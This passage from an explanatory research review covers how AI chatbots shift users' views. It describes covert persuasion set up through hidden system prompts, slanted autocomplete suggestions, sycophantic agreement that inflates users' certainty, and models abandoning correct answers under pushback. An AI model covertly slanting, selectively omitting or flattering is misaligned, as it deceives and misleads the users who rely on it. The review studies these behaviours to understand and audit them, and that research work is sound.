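The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% whom the argument never reached. Dividing by the share exposed gives a rough effect per exposed person:

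0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This assumes that the comparison groups did not see the same arguments, and that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never saw UBI mentioned. The second assumption could be wrong if, for example, the instruction also made the chatbot's replies about automation more pessimistic in conversations where it didn't name UBI. Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people for whom the chatbot had argued its assigned side. The instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points, which gives an estimated effect of 0.068 SD on those people. By either method, the instruction's effect on the people it reached was less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

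One likely reason is that the message was so short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and people in the covert conversations were busy with something else. Repetition doesn't seem to have made up for this. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for UBI went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their attitudes didn't change any more.

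Timing also matters. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD. (This is only suggestive, because people's own chatbot use determined who was in this group.)

The open conversation's effect would presumably have faded too. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD after a month. The lasting effect of an open conversation might then be about twice that of covert argument on the people it reached, rather than five or ten times as large. Velez and colleagues planned a later survey that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

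The covert group rated their chatbot as a little more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they didn't trust it less or send it fewer messages. A company that tried this might annoy some users, but the experiment gives little reason to expect them to leave quickly.

### What happens once the topic comes up

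Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested the effect of a slanted chatbot on people's views of social media. For nine days in July 2026, they randomly gave people a chatbot instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The instructions applied only when social media came up, and the researchers paid people to discuss it. People with the slanted chatbot ended up 0.168 standard deviations (SD) more favourable to social media than those with the balanced one. The difference was still 0.101 SD three weeks later, but had mostly disappeared after about nine weeks.

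This effect is five times the size of the one on UBI, so a covert slant can work when the person is already discussing the topic. That situation also resembles ordinary use in one important way, since someone who asks about social media has chosen the subject but hasn't asked for one side of it. Most of the shift was in answers to the questions about harm. People became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, so the slant changed what they believed about the evidence as well as their attitude.

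The potential effect of covert persuasion therefore depends on how often people raise political subjects. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%.

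Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that pay people to talk with chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make ordinary users sit through an argument they didn't ask for. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would be easier to detect. They suggest that outside auditors could regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also argues that AI is unlikely to durably change public opinion at scale, since most people will go on consuming little political news. It makes an exception for governments that control how AI is developed, because they could build their preferred narratives into it.

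The UBI experiment is good evidence against the specific worry that a chatbot could change people's politics by slipping in occasional remarks. It covered only one issue, and the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained. They expect even smaller effects on issues where people's views are more settled. But they changed only the system prompt, and post-training the chatbot for persuasion might have made its occasional remarks more effective.

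The experiment also tested only what a chatbot adds. If someone asks what governments could do about jobs lost to automation, a slanted chatbot could leave universal basic income (UBI) off the list, or give three objections to it before the first benefit, without saying anything that sounds like advocacy. The social media test came closer to this because the researchers told the model not to volunteer harms and to search for favourable sources. But they also told it to argue for the benefits, so the effect of omission alone is unknown. An auditor would have trouble spotting an omission in a single reply and would need to compare many replies.

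Small effects can matter when one company serves very many people. A one-percentage-point shift among 10 million voters would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The experiment can't establish that a shift of this size would occur, because the confidence interval for the estimated shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

### Suggestions inside a person's own text

A writing assistant suggests the next words while a person is writing, without an opening in a conversation, and the suggestion appears where they are already looking.

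Research on slanted suggestions goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early LLM, and a hidden prompt made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

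Writers with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. Their answers to a later survey question also shifted, by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one. Among those with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

Part of the difference in the posts came from paid participants accepting suggestions to finish sooner, and the people who wrote fastest were the most affected. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the assistant's slant still showed in the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing.

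Few people noticed the slant. Among writers who agreed with the assistant's slant, only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests, some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and some had no help. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who had the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those of the unaided group. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't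 explain the shift.

The other experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had measured participants' views weeks earlier. The views of those with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not change. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

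In the experiment on testing, attitudes differed even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. These people chose to refuse, so the comparison could be biased. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with an assistant accept less of what it suggests. If the same happened here, those who refused everything were probably against the tests to begin with, and the true effect on them may be larger than the measured difference.

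In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how a suggestion could affect someone who rejects it. They interviewed 19 people while replaying a recording of each person's writing session. Writers typically paused to think of their next point, and the suggestion arrived before they had one. One participant recalled, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." From then on the writer was deciding whether they agreed with the suggested point, a test that many suggestions could pass. Another participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

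This is closer to the problem of omission than to argument. The suggestion replaces what the writer would have come up with alone, even though it may be true and the writer may sincerely agree with it. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that the more suggestions people saw on a topic, such as mental health, the more they wrote about it, even in the text they typed themselves. Some of this association probably runs the other way, because a model continues whatever the writer has started on. The people interviewed felt in full control throughout because they could always delete the text.

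Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison had made ChatGPT's arguments more than a quarter less persuasive by warning people that it favoured the opposing party. People may find it easier to discount a claim from a biased source than an essay they wrote themselves, which looks like their own opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitude to fit what they have written, infer their attitude from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

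The half-point shift is much larger than the 0.05 points from eight weeks of covert chatbot argument, but these experiments share the weakness that Velez and colleagues identified in research on chatbots. The researchers paid people to write about a political topic and measured their attitudes soon afterwards. In ordinary use, people presumably use writing assistants mostly for emails and work documents, where a political slant has few chances to appear. When they do write about the topic, they will almost certainly be exposed to the slant, but the researchers did not measure how often that happens or whether the shift lasts.

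### When nobody has told the model to persuade

Ordinary assistants can also change the opinion a person puts into writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. The researchers asked people to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

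People made edits only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Separate readers, who did not know which version was which, rated the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. A pop-up warning that AI tends to do this did not lead writers to edit more or to prefer their own version more often.

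Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce the extremity it added. Having it produce several drafts and automatically choosing the one closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity by about half, but people then preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. People apparently liked sounding confident and clear, and readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme. A company that made its assistant more faithful to writers' positions might therefore lose some users.

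Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own views changed. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than unaided ones did, and the difference was larger where the AI had most changed how readers saw the writer.

Chatbots that are not instructed to persuade also influence the people who talk to them. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and used six models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters of participants discussed one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers set the model up as a discussion partner and gave it no side to argue, yet about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

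To judge whether such changes are good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared them with the results of deliberative polls. Organisers of these polls survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had already run such polls on all 65 proposals. The average shifts after talking to a chatbot tended to go in the same direction as the shifts in the polls. There was no such relationship in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects.

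This is influence, because people left with different opinions from those they would otherwise have held, but it may be benign. People who disagree about tax can't agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion on it, but they might agree that reading balanced material and hearing from opponents is a fair way to change one's mind. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as that process would, it is plausibly because it gives them information and reasons they lacked. A hidden instruction to promote UBI can't be defended this way, because whoever wrote the instruction chose the direction.

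The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Hewitt and colleagues point out. Experts choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and no choice is perfectly neutral. Models learn partly from the same kind of expert writing, so the models and the polls could agree because they share a slant. A match in direction also doesn't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons. And 34 of the 65 proposals were about chatbots themselves, in which the companies that make them have an obvious interest. Hewitt and colleagues say that a departure from the polls would be especially worrying if it benefited the model's maker.

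In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but after the chatbot conversations it was essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a political opponent met in person is less likely than a chatbot to flatter. They did not test this explanation.

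## How agreement from a chatbot makes people more certain

Hewitt and colleagues suspected that flattery kept their chatbots from narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever each user already thinks, so its effects on different users can cancel out, and a survey of average opinion may show no change. Individual users, including those who are wrong, can still become more certain of their views.

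### Why training on ratings produces agreement

Post-training on human ratings can turn a mild preference for agreeable replies into a very agreeable chatbot. Here is an invented example. Raters pick the agreeable reply over the critical one 55% of the time. The preference model then scores the agreeable reply higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. The developer trains the chatbot on these scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(score difference / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1:

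e^(0.2 / 0.1) = e² ≈ 7.4

After training on a learned reward, a chatbot that was equally likely to agree or criticise agrees about 88% of the time. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shapira and colleagues that such training amplifies agreement whenever the learned reward favours agreeing over correcting.

Raters don't have to be vain to reward agreement. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, points out that a model can easily seem helpful by assuming the user is right. Raters who can't check an answer may also judge it by how well it fits what they already believe.

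Ratings probably explain only part of why chatbots agree with users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model may treat a request for help with a hypothesis as a request for examples that support it. A model trained to continue text may also favour text consistent with the user's last message. Either tendency would produce agreement even if raters did not prefer it.

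### When the evidence comes from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths show that a sycophantic chatbot would mislead even someone who is immune to flattery and weighs every piece of evidence by Bayes's rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. For people who do enjoy praise, that pleasure alone might explain why agreement sways them.

This ideal user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and mentions it to the chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores h\* and replies with an example of what really happens in the world. As such examples pile up, the user's belief settles on the hypothesis that fits the truth best. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives an example, d₁, of the kind one would expect if h\* were true. The user doesn't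 know this and updates as usual:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σₖ p(d₁ | k) × p(k | d₀)

The sum on the bottom runs over every hypothesis k. It is the probability that the user gave to d₁ before seeing it.

To get the average belief after this exchange, multiply the formula by how often each example turns up and add the results. Because the user names each hypothesis as often as they believe it, d₁ turns up with a probability of Σ p(d₁ | h\*) × p(h\* | d₀), added over every h\* the user might name. This is the same sum as the one on the bottom, so the two cancel:

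average belief in h = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

This last sum is over all possible examples, whose probabilities under h add up to 1, so the average belief is the same as it was before the conversation.

Suppose 100 users are undecided between hypotheses A and B. An example favours A 60% of the time if A is true and 40% of the time if B is true. Of the 50 users who name A, 30 get an example that favours A. Of the 50 who name B, 20 get an example that favours A. So 50 users move up to 60% belief in A and 50 move down to 40%. The average belief in A is still 50%, but nobody is undecided any more, and chance determined who moved towards the truth. A user who keeps naming the same hypothesis will see a long run of examples typical of it and become nearly certain of it, as they would if it were true.

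The exact balance holds only if people name hypotheses in proportion to their belief, which is a strong assumption. If people who are 70% sure of A always name A, one exchange raises their average belief to 71%, and further exchanges raise it more. Sycophancy would then strengthen whichever view people already favoured, true or false.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants chatted with GPT-5.1 and tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then gave them two more sets, one at a time, and they guessed and rated their confidence again after each.

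The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people who see 2-4-6 think of something narrower, such as "goes up by 2". Seeing 8-10-12 doesn't help them, because it fits both rules, but 2-8-14 fits only the true rule, so it shows that their guess is wrong. Some participants used a chatbot instructed to choose sets that fitted their guess, and others used one instructed to choose sets that broke it. A third version went through a fixed list of random even numbers, and a fourth had no instructions about which sets to choose.

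| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People were five times as likely to find the rule with random examples as with the default chatbot. Confidence fell in the random group, which was appropriate because the 70% who failed to find the rule had good reason to doubt their guesses. With the default chatbot, 94% failed, but confidence still rose on average. GPT-5.1 raised people's confidence without giving false information, since its examples fitted the true rule.

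The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Examples chosen to fit a guess led to fewer discoveries than examples chosen to contradict it (8.4% versus 14.1%), as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The gap between the default chatbot and random examples is large and clear, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, not a planned test of the main predictions.

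More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess. Perhaps the people who found the random numbers most frustrating gave up. But dropout can't explain the whole gap in discovery rates. If 16% of the random group had also left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

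A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which numbers to show. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the default chatbot. Only about six to twelve people in each group found it, so the difference may be chance. Still, praise did not seem to be the main obstacle. The choice of examples held people back, and a chatbot can choose unhelpful examples even when its tone is neutral.

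### How true facts can lead to a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, apply similar reasoning to long conversations, prompted by reports of people who came to hold wild beliefs after weeks of chatting. In their example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

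1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact favours the true view with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whichever supports the view that the user has just voiced, and makes something up if neither does.
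4. The user updates by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and a new round begins.

A fact that favours the false view is (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely if that view is correct as it is if the view is wrong. Each message reporting such a fact therefore multiplies the user's odds on the false view by 1.5, and each message for the true view divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50-50 has odds of 1, and 99% confidence means odds of 99. Since 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 and 1.5¹² ≈ 130, the user passes 99% after receiving 12 more messages for the false view than for the true one.

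Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false view. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half of them did. Even when it was sycophantic in only a tenth of the rounds, the rate was clearly higher than with an impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to make things up seems an obvious remedy. It can then support a false view only if at least one of the two facts does, but this happens quite often:

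1 − (3/5)² = 0.64

When a user voices the false view, the truthful sycophant can reply with a fact favouring it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When the user voices the true view, the truthful sycophant reports a fact against it only if both facts are against it, which happens 16% of the time. For a user at 50-50, these rates average 40%, so at first this chatbot is no more misleading than an impartial one. It becomes more misleading once the user leans towards the false view. After three more messages for the false view than against it, the user's belief in that view reaches 77%. At that point, 53% of the chatbot's messages favour the false view, so the conversation tends to push the user further in the wrong direction. An impartial chatbot would still favour the truth 60% of the time.

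In the simulations, truthfulness made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it. Costello and colleagues found the same weakness when they instructed GPT-4o to be accurate.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its messages, but not how often the chatbot was being sycophantic. This user could estimate the chatbot's sycophancy from its replies and discount them accordingly. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy was so obvious that the user disregarded the replies. A sycophantic chatbot that selected true facts misled the informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because selected facts show fewer signs of bias.

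This informed user's risk is limited, because someone who understands the chatbot correctly and is 99% sure will be wrong only about one time in a hundred. Averaged over all levels of sycophancy, the rate of false certainty therefore can't be much above 1%. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. Real users understand chatbots far less well, so their risk presumably lies between the informed user's and the trusting user's. But they also have the advantage of being able to ask a friend or read a newspaper, while the simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot.

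### Quarrels and self-image

Experiments with people suggest that agreement has similar effects when the subject is their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as deceiving or hurting someone.

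The models usually express approval indirectly. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire". It seems unlikely that the forum was wrong in half of these cases, although strangers voting online may be harsher than a sensible friend.

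Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either an agreeable chatbot or a more critical one. Participants in both experiments answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

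| Agreeable chatbot compared with critical one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far in the right people felt (points) | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (points) | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants in both experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If ordinary users give similar ratings and developers train on them, the next model will be even more agreeable. In the published version of the study, which had more than 2,400 participants, people judged the agreeable and critical chatbots to be equally objective, according to Stanford University.

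The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. The user therefore gets a biased selection of evidence, much as people in the number game saw only examples that fitted their guess.

These experiments compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, without a group that got no advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were at fault, and it is unclear how much the agreeable one added to what they already felt. The conflicts chosen for the live conversations were also ambiguous and fairly minor, so feeling more in the right was not necessarily a mistake. Finally, people reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

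According to Batista and Griffiths's summary of a study by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also came to rate themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average". They too preferred the sycophantic replies. A person who leaves a conversation with a higher opinion of their own intelligence may be less inclined to check the next answer, though the study's reported results don't establish this.

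### How often current models give way

Sycophancy can also make a chatbot abandon a correct answer. UNESCO and University College London tested this for a report on climate information in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, before the researchers offered any evidence. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Some models eventually endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models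 are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that climate scientists judged the models' open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work, so general ignorance of the subject doesn't explain these failures.

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that the rate depends heavily on the question. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pressed three times for one particular answer or view.

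| What the user pressed for | Model endorsed it at the end |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer to an easily checked factual question | 1.3% |
| Wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| Wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes at least four clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

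The puzzle results show that whether a model gives in often depends on its ability. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could. When the researchers retested two models with reasoning at its maximum, the models solved almost all of the puzzles and never gave in. Clever or emotional pressure worked no better than plain repetition.

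More reasoning didn't have the same effect on personal choices. Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%. Without extra reasoning, the eight models' endorsement rates ranged from 38.6% for Grok 4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. A person asking whether to move in with a partner could therefore get much more encouragement from one company's chatbot than from another's.

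Models give in more often when a user keeps arguing for longer. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another AI played a user who was confidently mistaken, for example about traffic lights detecting cars by weight, and who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. The four commercial models had accepted between 25% and 51% of the false premises within five turns, and between 65% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) by turn 25. These failures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model had never given the correct answer. The models gave in less often on stereotypes about groups of people (20% to 62% of the time), perhaps because developers specifically train them to reject stereotypes.

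Yang and colleagues found almost no movement on easily checked facts, perhaps because their conversations were short and scripted and their questions were probably more familiar. They also counted the model's final position, whereas Tang and colleagues ended the conversation the first time the model gave in, so it had no chance to recover. Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the 25-turn figures are best read as a test of endurance.

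The two studies disagree more seriously about why models give way. In most of the collapses where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct fact while the reply conceded the point, so ignorance can't explain those cases. This was true of 83% of collapses on false premises for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both accounts may be right, since models may give way under short pressure mostly when they can't work out the answer, and under long pressure even when they can.

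Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor way for users to protect themselves. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges turn correct answers into wrong ones but don't fix wrong ones. Users are safer asking their question without revealing which answer they prefer, as Yang and colleagues recommend. In the terms of Batista and Griffiths's model, a chatbot that hasn't heard the user's guess can't choose examples to fit it.

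### When agreement is accurate or kind

A chatbot that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are sometimes right. Tests that only push a model toward wrong answers would give a perfect score to one that ignored every objection. *Who Flips?* (2026) cites a newer benchmark by Saadat and Nemzer that separates justified changes of answer from unjustified ones.

The 77% figure for personal choices is not an error rate either. If Dana, the accountant, has thought carefully about leaving her firm, a supportive reply may simply respect her decision. Respect can also be hard to tell apart from approval. When Yang and colleagues had people check the automated grading, the only two disputed cases in the main sample were replies along the lines of "it is your call, go ahead". Supporting examples can also be useful. Batista and Griffiths note that looking for cases that fit a hypothesis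 can be an efficient way to test it when such cases are rare, and that in creative work people often want a chatbot to build on their idea.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, notes that people who use chatbots for mental health support experience kind, validating replies as positive. A reply can be both warm and frank, but it seems hard to train models to be warm without also making them more agreeable. Yang and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) in which models trained to be warmer endorsed more of their users' errors.

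How much someone should learn from a chatbot's approval depends on how often it approves of people who are wrong. Take a person who is 50-50 about whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and suppose that the chatbot sides with 95% of people who are in the right. If it also sides with 51% of those in the wrong, the rate that Cheng and colleagues found on the Reddit posts, its approval should raise the person's confidence to:

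0.95 / (0.95 + 0.51) ≈ 65%

If a franker adviser sided with only 10% of people who were in the wrong, its agreement would justify about 90% confidence. Someone who can't tell this adviser from a more flattering one will tend to give their agreement the same weight. According to studies cited by Chandra and colleagues, some people discount a chatbot that always agrees, while others notice the flattery and welcome it.

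## How people reason when an AI offers the answer

People often ask a chatbot for an answer without bringing a view of their own. The chatbot then has no view to flatter, but they may stop thinking about the question. Suppose Dana asks how long her savings would last if she left her firm. She might go through the chatbot's calculation and notice that it left out her mortgage, or she might read "14 months" and start planning without checking it.

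*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) separates cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. Dana is offloading if she checks the sum, because she hands over part of the task but still judges the result, and surrendering if she adopts the figure with little or no scrutiny. Psychologists commonly distinguish fast intuition from slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system, whose answer can arrive before deliberation starts.

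Surrendering to an AI's answers can be sensible when the system is reliable. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time and a five-minute check catches half of its errors. A user who checks every answer would catch about one error for every 17 hours of checking. If the chatbot were right only 80% of the time, she would catch one every 50 minutes. Each check is worth less as the system improves, so people have a good reason to check less.

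### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in all, and preregistered their predictions. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

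People with access to the chatbot, GPT-4o, could choose whether to consult it. For each puzzle, a hidden instruction made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

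People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With access to one, people scored 71.0% when it was right, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower (the paper's abstract gives 15).

The 80% figure makes the harm look larger than it was. The wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the rest, its effect where people consulted it was:

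14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

Out of every 100 times people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it about 80 times. They would have been right without it in only about 27 of those 80 cases. In the rest, they would probably have given the tempting wrong answer anyway.

The experiments also can't show how hard people thought. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as "surrender". They rejected it and answered correctly 20% of the time, which counts as "offloading". In the remaining cases, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. This measure counts people as surrendering even if they worked carefully through the faulty explanation and found it convincing.

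Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after each puzzle, they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

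The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. These regular users did much better with a time limit and correct chatbot answers than people did with neither, but they had chosen how often to consult the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

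In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they got right. They also learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people without pay or feedback. They also adopted the AI's right answers slightly more often, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both pay and feedback, it is unclear which one helped.

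People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, both in the combined data and in each experiment with a reported comparison. In the combined data, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so, but neither trait predicted who followed the chatbot in the second experiment.

### How accurate an AI must be to help

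The first experiment allows a rough estimate of when access to an AI is worth having. Let x be the share of questions that the AI gets right. Using the abstract's figures, people gain 25 points when it is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, so they break even when:

25x = 15(1 − x), which gives x = 0.375

Access therefore helps on average when the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time (36% using the unrounded effects of 25.2 and 14.3). At 90% accuracy, people would gain an average of 25 × 0.9 − 15 × 0.1 = 21 points.

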